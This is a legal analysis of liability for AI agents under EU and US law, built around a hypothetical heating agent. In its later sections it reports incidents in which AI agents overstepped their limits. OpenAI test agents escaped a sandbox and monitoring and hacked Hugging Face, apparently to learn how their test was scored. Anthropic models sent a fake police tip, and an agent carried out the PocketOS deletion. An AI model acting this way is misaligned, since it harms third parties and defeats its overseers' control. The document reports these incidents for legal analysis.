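EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and many will be late. By August, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve countries had drafts and seven had taken first steps. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

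Germany is now among the countries that are on time. Januschewsky reports that the Bundestag passed its law on 8 October, and *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) confirms that it applies from 9 December. Austria still had no government bill in parliament on 4 December. Sweden's proposed law would apply only from 1 January 2027, according to the parliamentary notice *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (Sveriges riksdag, 2026).

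The delays matter because an EU directive on its own does not let one private party sue another. A tenant in a country that is late in implementing the directive would have to rely on existing national law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as the national law's wording permits. If that fails, the tenant may be able to claim compensation from the government for the delay.

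Even countries that meet the deadline will not apply identical rules. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) compares national laws and drafts. Most keep the development risk defence, but Finland's draft leaves it out. Denmark's draft would let courts order a company to compile new documents from information it already has, while Finland's would not require new material and would rule out fines for refusing. Not requiring new material seems hard to reconcile with the recitals, under which evidence includes documents the defendant has to compile from information it holds. A Finnish tenant might therefore receive raw logs where a Danish one would get a usable timeline. However, Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden propose less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", which could make a presumption easier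 to obtain.

### The proposal that the Commission withdrew

The tenants' claim against the heating company depends on fault, so the Product Liability Directive does little for it. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for such claims. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, and in some cases presume that a company's fault had caused what the AI did. The tenants would still have had to show that the heating company was at fault, but the presumption could have helped them link that fault to the closed valve.

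The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive. A year later, the centrist parties that support the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, split over whether to revive it. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a debate on 22 October 2026 in which the Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, compared AI to a phone charger that explodes at home, for which everyone would hold the manufacturer liable. She wants a liability act that also covers testing and development.

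The centre-right's Arba Kokalari answered that the AI Act is already a full rulebook, parts of which are not yet in force, and accused the other side of "screaming for more regulation". Soares (2026) reported in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* that the Commission also defended the withdrawal. According to Jahangir (2026) in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had repeatedly said the AI Act is enough to deal with the risks of autonomous agents.

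Van Sparrentak's comparison is weaker than it sounds for AI products that companies sell, because the same directive will soon cover defective AI systems and defective chargers. It works better for AI that is still being tested. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, could not have claimed under the directive when OpenAI's agents broke into it in summer 2026, because it is a company. A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving it never put the product on the market or into service.

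Kokalari is right that it is hard to judge a law before all of it applies. But the AI Act is mainly about preventing harm, and a fine for breaking it would not pay for repairs to the tenants' flats. The Act helps the tenants indirectly, because breaking a mandatory safety rule can lead a court to presume a defect, but only in a claim against a manufacturer. Not everyone on the centre-right agrees with Kokalari, either. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI governance, told Jahangir that Axel Voss, who belongs to the same political group as Kokalari, is among the members who see gaps in the law.

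### The American dispute over whether software is a product

In the United States, product liability is mostly state law, and the tenants would probably make two arguments against the vendor. The first is that the agent's design was defective. In many states they would have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. The law firm FKKS expects plaintiffs to point to missing guardrails, a lack of human approval for high-stakes actions, or poor testing against foreseeable misuse. For the heating agent, adding a temperature check would be a cheap and obvious alternative design.

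The second argument is failure to warn, meaning the vendor did not adequately disclose the agent's limits. This looks weaker, because the heating company presumably knew it had given software control of its valves. American design claims are often less strict than "strict liability" implies, because asking whether a safer design was reasonable comes close to asking whether the vendor took reasonable care. FKKS thinks that negligence may become the dominant claim, and that deploying an agent with little oversight may look careless later even if it seems acceptable today.

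The vendor could first argue that its software is not a product. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, defines a product mainly as tangible property distributed commercially. Rodgers v. Christie (2020) concerned a risk score that New Jersey judges used when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. A woman sued after a man whom a court had released allegedly killed her son. A federal appeals court held that the scoring system was not a product under New Jersey law, partly because information and recommendations are not products.

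Garcia v. Character Technologies (2025), by contrast, allowed product liability claims to proceed against the company behind the Character.AI chatbot app. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida treated the app as a product to the extent that Garcia's claims concerned its design, such as the lack of age checks, and not the ideas or expression in the conversations. The judge also let Garcia proceed against Google, which had allegedly supplied a component. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the ruling is only one trial judge's view at an early stage.

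On that reasoning, the tenants have a stronger case than Garcia did, because their complaint is about a missing safeguard and a closed valve, and no one was harmed by something they read. The question hardly comes up when the software is part of a machine. In August 2025, the jury in Benavides v. Tesla, a case about the carmaker's driver-assistance software, found that Tesla had sold a defective design and failed to warn about it. Florida's attorney general has now sued OpenAI over the design of ChatGPT. FKKS explains that such lawsuits focus on design partly to avoid Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from many claims over content that other people provide.

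American law also limits claims for lost money, under the economic loss rule. If a product fails to do its job, or damages only itself, the buyer generally has to rely on the contract. In East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval (1986), the Supreme Court applied this rule to faulty ship turbines that had damaged only themselves. The heating company could not normally use product liability to recover its 90,000 euros, and its contract with the vendor may well exclude such losses. But a housing company could sue over its burst pipes, because American product liability also protects a company's property. The vendor would be more exposed to such claims in the United States than in Europe.

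A bill before Congress would settle whether AI is a product by treating AI systems as products under federal law. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would let people sue developers for defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, or selling an unreasonably dangerous system. A deployer would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it, much like a company that modifies a product under the EU directive. The heating company did neither when it accepted the vendor's settings, so the tenants would still need another law to make it pay. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports a broader push by senators from both parties to make both makers and users of advanced AI models civilly and criminally liable when someone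 misuses the models.

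## What must a deployer do under the EU AI Act?

The EU AI Act gives the heating company its own duties, which apply whether or not anyone gets hurt. Most apply only if the AI system is "high-risk", and none requires a person to approve each valve command. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 at the earliest and rewrote the definition used to decide whether the heating agent is high-risk.

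### Which systems are high-risk

An AI system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be a product, or a safety component of a product, that an outside body must check under EU product safety law, as with many medical devices. Or its use may be listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas, including employment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure.

Whether a system falls under the list depends on its intended purpose, which the provider defines in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a vendor could not avoid the high-risk classification by forbidding high-risk uses in its terms of service if its marketing promotes them. The guidelines are not binding, since only the CJEU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

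Adding a human reviewer would not take a system off the list either. A reviewer matters only for a narrow exemption, which covers cases such as listed systems that do only procedural or preparatory work. The European Commission would also assess linked agents as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose, so the heating vendor could not avoid high-risk classification by selling one agent that recommends and another that executes.

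### Is the heating agent a safety component?

In the supply of heating, Annex III covers only AI systems that the provider intends as "safety components". Under the amended definition, a component qualifies if its purpose, like a frost alarm's, is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure may endanger them. The Omnibus excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, automation and the like, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

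If the vendor sells the agent to reduce heat losses, its purpose is optimisation, not safety. But its failure cut off homes in a frost and led to a tenant's injury, so it still seems to qualify in the second way.

The draft guidelines make this less certain. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's briefing, explains that in critical infrastructure they count only systems that directly protect its physical integrity, and exclude tools that merely optimise cost or performance. The drafts are broader about AI in regulated products. There, according to another law firm, Paul Weiss, calling a system a "performance optimiser" does not help if a realistic failure creates a physical hazard. The European Commission has also published examples for infrastructure:

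| AI system | High-risk? | The Commission's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Monitors traffic and adjusts the lights | Yes | It directly protects road users |
| Analyses traffic flow | No | It provides insights but does not change how anyone manages the traffic |
| Forecasts electricity demand | No | Other systems handle the core safety functions |
| Patrols a heating plant as a robot | No | It can detect problems but cannot intervene |

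The heating agent is probably a safety component, but the point will stay open until a court rules on it. The agent acts on the network directly, with no independent check, so it resembles the traffic lights more than the forecasting tool. The vendor could reasonably argue that an agent that runs the network every day does not fit the Act's description of safety components. A recital describes those for infrastructure as systems that protect it but that it does not need in order to function, such as fire alarm controls. But on that reading, a heating company would have fewer duties the more it depended on its agent, which is hard to reconcile with a definition that covers dangerous failures.

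Another condition could exclude many companies. According to McCann FitzGerald, the drafts cover only operators that a government has designated as "critical entities" under a separate directive. If a small town's heating company had no such designation, the same agent would not be high-risk there, even though it could burst the same pipes. This section assumes for now that the heating company is a critical entity and its agent is high-risk.

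### What Article 26 requires

The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the deployer's main duties. They would apply to the heating company roughly as follows:

| Duty | In the heating example |
|---|---|
| Follow the provider's instructions | Use the agent only under the conditions in the vendor's manual |
| Assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support they need | Train the on-call engineer and let the engineer overrule the agent |
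| Ensure that the input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative | Check that the sensor readings are good enough for decisions about valves |
| Monitor the system, and suspend and report it if it may be dangerous | Stop using the agent if it starts recommending risky closures |
| Report serious incidents immediately | Tell the vendor about the injury first, then any importer or distributor and the authority |
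| Keep the logs it controls for at least six months | Store the agent's record of what it recommended |
| Inform workers and their representatives before using the system on them at work | Tell the engineers if the agent will direct or assess their work |
| Inform people if the system makes or assists decisions about them | Probably nothing, since the agent decides about a substation |
| Cooperate with the authorities | Help them investigate the accident |

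The company seems to have followed the vendor's instructions, because it accepted the agent's default settings, but that would not be enough. If a deployer has reason to think that a system may be dangerous even when used correctly, it must suspend the system and tell the provider or distributor and the authority. An unexplained closure on a mild October day could have given the company such a reason. The duty to monitor means that somebody should have been looking for one, but in the original story nobody had that job.

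The company runs its own sensors, so it would also have to consider whether readings that leave out the outdoor temperature are good enough. Its engineer would need real authority over the agent. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) contrasts the duty to assign competent overseers with a less strict duty on deployers of every AI system, high-risk or not. They must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but don't have to guarantee that any employee reaches a particular level.

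How useful the logs are depends on what the vendor builds. Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life, so that people can identify dangerous situations and monitor how it operates. Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of the deployer. If the logs are stored on the vendor's servers, the vendor is probably responsible for keeping them.

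Both retention duties cover only logs that the AI system generates. The valve controller contains no AI and may count as a separate system, so the company might be free to delete the record of when the valve moved. Six months is also shorter than the three years people generally have to bring a claim under the Product Liability Directive, although the Act requires longer storage if the system's purpose makes it appropriate.

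The vendor would also have to report the accident to the authority, normally within 15 days of learning about it, or within two days if the accident seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure.

Two further rules might have helped the tenants, but neither applies to critical infrastructure. Article 27 requires public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and some banks and insurers to assess how a high-risk system could affect people's fundamental rights before they use it. Article 86 entitles people to an explanation of the AI's role in a decision that seriously affects them. The exemptions presumably exist because infrastructure systems are seldom used to judge individuals. Someone refused a loan because of a credit score from a high-risk system could demand an explanation from the bank, but the tenants could only complain to the national authority.

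### Does a person have to approve each action?

In general, no. Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remember that people tend to rely too much on automated output
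- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse an output, or decide not to use the system
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

A system can carry out every recommendation automatically, without prior approval, and still comply, provided that someone can step in effectively. How much oversight it needs depends on its risks, autonomy and context.

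The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, such as by comparing faces in a crowd with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have each verified it separately, and the system must log who they were. EU or national lawmakers can waive the two-person check for police, border, migration and asylum authorities if they consider it disproportionate. Article 26 also bars police from making a decision with adverse legal effects solely because a system identified someone after the event, for example in recorded footage.

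Since lawmakers wrote an approval rule for face matching, they presumably left one out for heating valves on purpose. The difference makes practical sense because each match concerns one identifiable person, who might be arrested as a result, whereas a heating agent may issue hundreds of routine commands a day. An engineer who had to approve all those commands would probably soon stop reading them.

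Article 14 would still restrict how the heating agent works, because the oversight has to be effective. If the engineer could reopen the valve remotely within minutes, an alert and an override might be enough. If reopening it meant a two-hour drive, the vendor would probably have to add an approval step or a delay for closures in cold weather. Pressing the stop button after the agent has closed the valve would leave the valve closed, which is unsafe in a frost, so a compliant design might have to reopen it automatically.

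For an action as quick and destructive as the PocketOS deletion, requiring approval or a delay may be the only oversight that works. But that isn't written in the Act, which initially leaves the choice of measures to the provider. A vendor that chose an alert would be relying on the engineer to notice the mistake, and there is evidence that people often don't.

### When the heating company becomes the provider

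Article 25 transfers the provider's duties to a deployer, or any other company, that puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, substantially modifies such a system, or changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk.

The heating company does none of these things by accepting the vendor's settings. If the vendor had instead sold a general office assistant and the company had connected it to the valves, the company would need the risk management, technical documentation and built-in oversight that the Act requires of a provider, even though it did not build the system.

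The original vendor would no longer count as the provider of that system. Under the amended article, it would have to give the heating company documentation, information about known failures, and technical access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that its product must not be turned into a high-risk system. A cautious vendor will therefore specify this, and the heating company, which knows least about the software, may have to meet the provider's duties without help. The Commission has been preparing separate guidelines on how these responsibilities pass along the supply chain.

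Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with whoever supplies its AI model (here, the developer) or other components. The agreement must specify the information and technical access the provider needs to comply, and the Omnibus lets authorities fine companies that don't make one. The agreement could help the heating vendor find out how the model behaves in unusual conditions, but it binds only the companies that make it and would give the tenants no right to see the information.

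### Fines, dates and the exemption for older systems

A deployer that breaches Article 26 faces a fine of up to 15 million euros or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. The Omnibus extends this lower limit to "small mid-caps", which Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes as somewhat larger companies with fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of up to 150 million euros or a balance sheet of up to 129 million. A heating company with a turnover of 100 million euros would face a fine of at most 3 million euros if it had 400 employees, but up to 15 million if it had 800.

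A national authority would decide on the fine. The Omnibus makes the Commission's AI Office the sole supervisor of many systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, but national authorities still supervise systems used in critical infrastructure.

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 but now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. (AI in machinery will instead have to meet equivalent requirements under the EU's machinery rules.) One reason for the delay is that the technical standards companies need are late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 and have so far published one standard, on quality management. The Commission wanted the start date to depend on when the standards were ready,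 but according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), Parliament and the member states insisted on fixed dates. The duties will therefore start even if the standards are still missing.

Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption covers a whole type and model, so a vendor that has lawfully sold one unit before 2 December 2027 can keep selling the same design to new customers without meeting the high-risk requirements. If the agent is intended for public authorities, the vendor and its customers must still comply by 2 August 2030.

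In the heating case, if the vendor launched the agent in January 2027, as assumed earlier, the high-risk duties described above would not apply to the vendor or the heating company when the pipes burst in a later winter, unless the agent's design had changed significantly since December 2027. The tenants would also lose an argument against the vendor, because a court cannot presume a product defect from the breach of a logging rule that did not apply.

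Vendors update software all the time, and it is uncertain which updates count as a significant change. The Act's recitals equate a significant change with a "substantial modification". Replacing the underlying model might well qualify, while correcting a spelling mistake in the agent's alerts would not. Adding a temperature check is harder to classify. If it counted, the vendor would have a reason not to add it, because the update that protected the tenants would also bring all the high-risk duties into force.

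### What the Act leaves out

The Act gives the tenants no right to compensation, and it has few rules for agents outside the high-risk list. That list does not include the heating company's purchasing agent or a coding agent like the one at PocketOS, so the Act does not require their deployers to keep logs, assign an overseer or suspend an agent that behaves dangerously. A few general rules still apply, including the duty to support AI literacy, bans on practices such as harmful manipulation, and transparency rules for systems that deal with people or generate content.

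The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* argues that agents need no category of their own, because the definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models already cover them. It also says that a model's autonomy and use of tools can help determine whether it poses "systemic risk", in which case its developer must assess and manage the dangers of agentic use. The Commission calls these views "only preliminary". The Omnibus also mentions agentic AI, in a list of codes that describe which technologies an inspection body is qualified to assess. This creates no new duty for deployers.

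Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, warned that the Act's definition of an AI system might not capture what agents do autonomously (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU Commission’s preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*). The Commission's position is more convincing. The definition covers outputs "such as" recommendations and decisions, so the list is open, and an agent's request to close a valve is an output that influences a physical environment.

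A more serious objection is that Annex III sorts systems by purpose, while the damage an agent can do also depends on its permissions. PocketOS's agent, for example, had a harmless task but had access to a password with broad permissions. The Commission can add uses to Annex III, but only within the eight existing areas, and software development is not one of them.

Defenders of the Act can reply that providers of agents also have obligations under the GDPR, the Cyber Resilience Act and several other EU laws, as *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) points out. Developers' duties also apply whatever a customer uses the model for. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand access to the most advanced models, but it had only 36 people to evaluate them, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Under the Omnibus, the AI Office is to get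 adequate resources, subject to the EU's normal budget procedure.

Incidents during testing have made the dispute more urgent. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, reports that legal experts began to question how far the EU's powers reach after models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI got into real companies' systems. Hamish Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, told Soares that "current safeguards against AI threats are entirely inadequate". Stronger supervision of developers might prevent some of these break-ins, but it would do less about a company that gives an ordinary coding agent access to a password with unlimited permissions, because under the AI Act neither that company nor the agent's vendor has to limit what the agent can reach.

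## Who is liable when an AI agent does what nobody ordered?

The heating company gave its agent control of the valves, so closing one was at least the kind of action the agent was meant to take. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's computers. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to, and the company had meant to keep them off the internet. California has since sued OpenAI, and members of Congress have proposed new laws, partly because American hacking law assumes that a hacker is a person who intends to break in.

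### What OpenAI set up and what it knew

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its agents were behind the attack. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, then investigated. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's (2026) summary of the findings, more than 1,200 agents used a message board that OpenAI had not approved, and about 700 of them carried out the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI scored the test. So nobody ordered the break-in, but OpenAI had set the task that led to it.

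The state describes OpenAI's part in the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November. These are allegations that it still has to prove:

- OpenAI puts safeguards on the models it releases, but deliberately omits or removes them when it trains and tests experimental ones. For those it relied on a sandbox, meaning an isolated test environment, and on monitoring.
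- It knew that the models could carry out cyberattacks on their own and did not behave predictably. It had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade.
- In the weeks before the attack, it "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped the sandbox and were misusing other organisations' resources.
- The attack lasted about two and a half days. By OpenAI's own account, it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

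The third allegation leaves open whether staff saw the signs and carried on or missed them, and a lot may depend on which happened. If they saw the signs, OpenAI knew its agents were loose, which is close to what some hacking laws require; otherwise, the company was at most careless.

### Why existing law struggles

The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, generally applies to someone who intentionally gets into a computer without permission. OpenAI intended to run a test, so it has a good defence unless prosecutors can show that somebody there meant the agents to enter other people's systems. A court can't convict the agents themselves. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing on 30 September that the need to prove intent could limit hacking laws, because lawmakers had human perpetrators in mind (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability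 for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026).

If a human tester had broken into Hugging Face to do better on an internal test, the tester would have had the necessary intent, and OpenAI might have been vicariously liable. When software does the same thing, there is no human wrongdoer, as with Air Canada's chatbot.

Negligence doesn't require intent, but Hugging Face would have to show that the harm was foreseeable. Courts usually ask whether a company could foresee that kind of harm, not the exact sequence of events, so it wouldn't matter that nobody expected the agents to pick Hugging Face. A company that tests its models' hacking ability with the safeguards off can surely foresee hacking.

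Other accidents are harder to foresee. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that Anthropic's models sent a fake tip to the police during one of the company's tests. A person who knowingly did that would usually be committing a crime, but few engineers would have listed it among the test's risks.

A victim who proves carelessness may still lose the case if the harm was purely financial. In 2019 the California Supreme Court held that businesses near a huge gas leak could not sue in negligence for lost income alone. If the break-in mainly cost Hugging Face staff time and investigators' fees, OpenAI could argue that the same rule bars its claim. Hugging Face would have a stronger claim if the break-in damaged data or equipment.

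Stanciuc also quotes a warning from Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, that an agent might do something that would be criminal if a person did it, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". Weil seems right about cases where every company took reasonable care and an agent still did something bizarre. Philosophers also find it hardest to say who is to blame in those cases. His claim is weaker in the Hugging Face case if the state is right that OpenAI skipped basic precautions.

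In *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI*, Bolt (2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, holds the human operators of AI agents accountable rather than the agents themselves. The consultant Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, expects responsibility to fall on the people who wrote an agent's instructions, granted its authority and controlled the evidence.

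"Tool" is a poor description of what happened in July, since the agents used means that nobody had chosen. But Ferguson's point is about who is accountable, and it works well for the FTC, which can act against unfair or deceptive business practices without proving intent. It is less useful to prosecutors. Zweifel-Keegan writes in *A view from DC* that consumer protection liability extends to what autonomous agents do, but criminal hacking laws may not be so broad.

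Ferguson was once more protective of AI developers. In 2024, as an FTC commissioner, he dissented when the agency penalised Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake reviews. He objected to punishing the developer of a general-purpose tool because other people could misuse it. His two positions are consistent if whoever operates a tool is responsible for what it does. OpenAI both built and ran its agents, so it can't shift responsibility to a customer. In the heating case, the same principle would make the heating company responsible and might excuse the vendor and the developer.

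European regulators face a different obstacle because the AI Act generally does not apply to research and testing before a model goes on the market. That may be why lawyers questioned the EU's reach after the break-ins. The Commission could respond that developers of the most advanced models must manage serious risks throughout a model's life.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC under the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. Under both laws, the state can challenge OpenAI's conduct without showing that anyone there wanted a break-in.

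The deception claim is the more conventional of the two. OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and with constant oversight, and the state says this was misleading. People at OpenAI made those statements, so this claim does not depend on how independently the agents acted. OpenAI can still dispute whether the statements were false, or specific enough to mislead anyone.

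A public nuisance is something that harms or endangers the community at large, such as a factory that pollutes a river. The state says OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance because it threatens any computer connected to the internet. The complaint's examples include power grids, emergency infrastructure, hospital systems and financial institutions, according to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026).

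Bonta has a helpful precedent. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a nuisance ruling against companies that had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing it was dangerous. The companies had to pay for the cleanup, and nobody had to prove that they meant to poison children. But in that case the lead was already on the walls of many houses, whereas no agent has shut down a California hospital. OpenAI can also argue that a series of break-ins, most of them minor, is not a harm to the whole community.

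The state's best answer is the number of incidents. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that most of the cases the company had identified were low severity, with little or no impact. Outsiders can't easily judge between these accounts. The state served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026) and complains that it received little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has been transparent and responsive.

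Pusateri also objected that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Anthropic, Meta and Google have disclosed similar attacks by their models. This is a fair complaint about how the state chose its defendant, but it is risky in a negligence case, because a danger that the whole industry knows about is foreseeable. Much would depend on when the labs knew, since what they learned after July does not show what OpenAI should have expected in July.

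Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change how it tests its models and to pay civil penalties. He also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices he calls risky, according to the Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). Barmann writes that the suit seeks "monetary damages", but the complaint's title mentions only penalties and court orders, neither of which is designed to compensate Hugging Face. Penalties under the Unfair Competition Law are at most $2,500 per violation, so the total could be trivial or enormous depending on whether the court counts one attack, 700 agents, or everyone who read a misleading statement.

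The press reports in Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026) show no court response from OpenAI as of 17 November. The article also mentions an industry-wide FTC investigation covering OpenAI, Anthropic and other labs. A coalition of state attorneys general has separately demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

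### What AB 316 rules out

Under a California law, AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". If the burst pipes were in California, the law would apply to the developer, the vendor and the heating company.

AB 316 does not make any of them liable. The tenants would still have to prove the usual elements of their claim, such as carelessness, causation and damage. The law expressly lets defendants present other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. So the vendor could not argue that the agent closed the valve by itself, but could argue that no reasonable company would have foreseen the closure. Both arguments may rest on the same evidence that the agent behaved in a way nobody expected. Courts will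 have to decide when an argument about foreseeability amounts to the barred defence that the agent acted by itself.

A lawsuit against OpenAI may test this soon. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit, sued over the Hugging Face attack in a complaint dated 29 September. The group argued that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). Unlike Bonta, LASST relies directly on California's hacking law. It cites AB 316 to preempt the argument that the agents, not the company, did the hacking (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*).

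AB 316 stops OpenAI from blaming the agents, but it does not establish that OpenAI knew what they were doing. That matters because the hacking law covers someone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer or causes someone else's access. LASST therefore also alleges that OpenAI knew before the attack that its agents were out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. If the evidence shows only that staff overlooked the warnings, this part of the case looks weak.

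LASST may also have to show that it is entitled to sue. The hacking law lets the owner or lessee of the affected computers or data bring a civil claim, and Hugging Face most obviously fits that description. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

### What Washington proposes

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want to solve the intent problem by amending the federal hacking statute. Their AI Agent Accountability Act has separate rules for developers and operators, which the Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) describes in some detail. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has drafted the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The Trump administration prefers to rely on lawsuits under existing laws. The Future of Life Institute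 (2026) has written a model bill for state legislatures.

| Proposal | Who would be liable | Under what standard | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act | The agent's developer | It knew or should have known that the agent could hack, and lacked reasonable safeguards | Hacking victims, and federal and state prosecutors |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | The agent's operator | It knew that the agent would recklessly cause hacking damage or loss | Hacking victims, and federal and state prosecutors |
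| CLAIM Act (draft) | The developer | It caused harm, even if it took reasonable care | Third parties |
| White House preference | Whoever existing law makes liable | Mostly negligence, product defect or deception | Whoever can already sue, and agencies such as the FTC |
| Future of Life Institute's model bill | Developers of the most advanced models | Strict liability, for catastrophic harm only | People who suffer that harm |

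Hawley and Murphy's standard for developers is close to ordinary negligence. Most advanced coding models can hack to some degree, and their developers know it, so disputes would nearly always be about whether the safeguards were reasonable. In the Hugging Face case, those safeguards are the sandbox and the monitoring. The state's allegations, if true, would probably be enough for liability under this standard.

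The standard for operators is harder to meet, at least in 葉's summary, because the operator must know what the agent will do. Roll Call describes Hawley's plan more loosely as liability for "reckless deployment", which would cover a company that knew about a serious risk and ignored it. The difference would matter to companies like PocketOS, because a small firm that leaves powerful passwords within an agent's reach may well be reckless, but it seldom knows that the agent will use them to attack anyone.

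Both kinds of liability are criminal as well as civil, and Murphy has said that executives could go to prison. The criminal liability is the most questionable part of the bill. Criminal law usually punishes carelessness only when it is gross, and "should have known" is a low threshold for a prison sentence. Prosecutors might also be reluctant to bring charges, in which case the bill would be enforced mostly through civil claims.

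The bill applies only to hacking, so it wouldn't help the tenants with the burst pipes. Trahan's draft might, because it covers harm caused by agents in general. It would make developers pay damages even if they had been careful, so the tenants wouldn't have to prove carelessness, the hardest part of their case. But the vendor built the heating agent on another company's model, so the tenants' claim would depend on which of the two counts as the developer. If it is the company that trained the model, the new rule might not apply to the vendor, which connected the agent to the valves.

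The Future of Life Institute answers that last worry, at least for catastrophes, in a one-page summary of its bill. It argues that victims "can't prove what they can't see", because developers' design and safety choices are hidden inside their labs. It adds that developers use contracts to shift liability onto smaller firms that have little ability to test or fix the underlying model. The complaint about contracts seems stronger for a failure inside the model than for the heating accident, which the vendor could have prevented with a thermometer.

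Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is that creators are "liable for what they build and generate". Taken literally, this sounds like strict liability and would require a new law, but the administration's position is that existing law works better than new rules would. Ohm partly agrees. He told the Senate that the common law, the body of rules judges develop case by case, is flexible enough to deal with new situations. But he also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers, so he evidently does not think the common law alone is enough.

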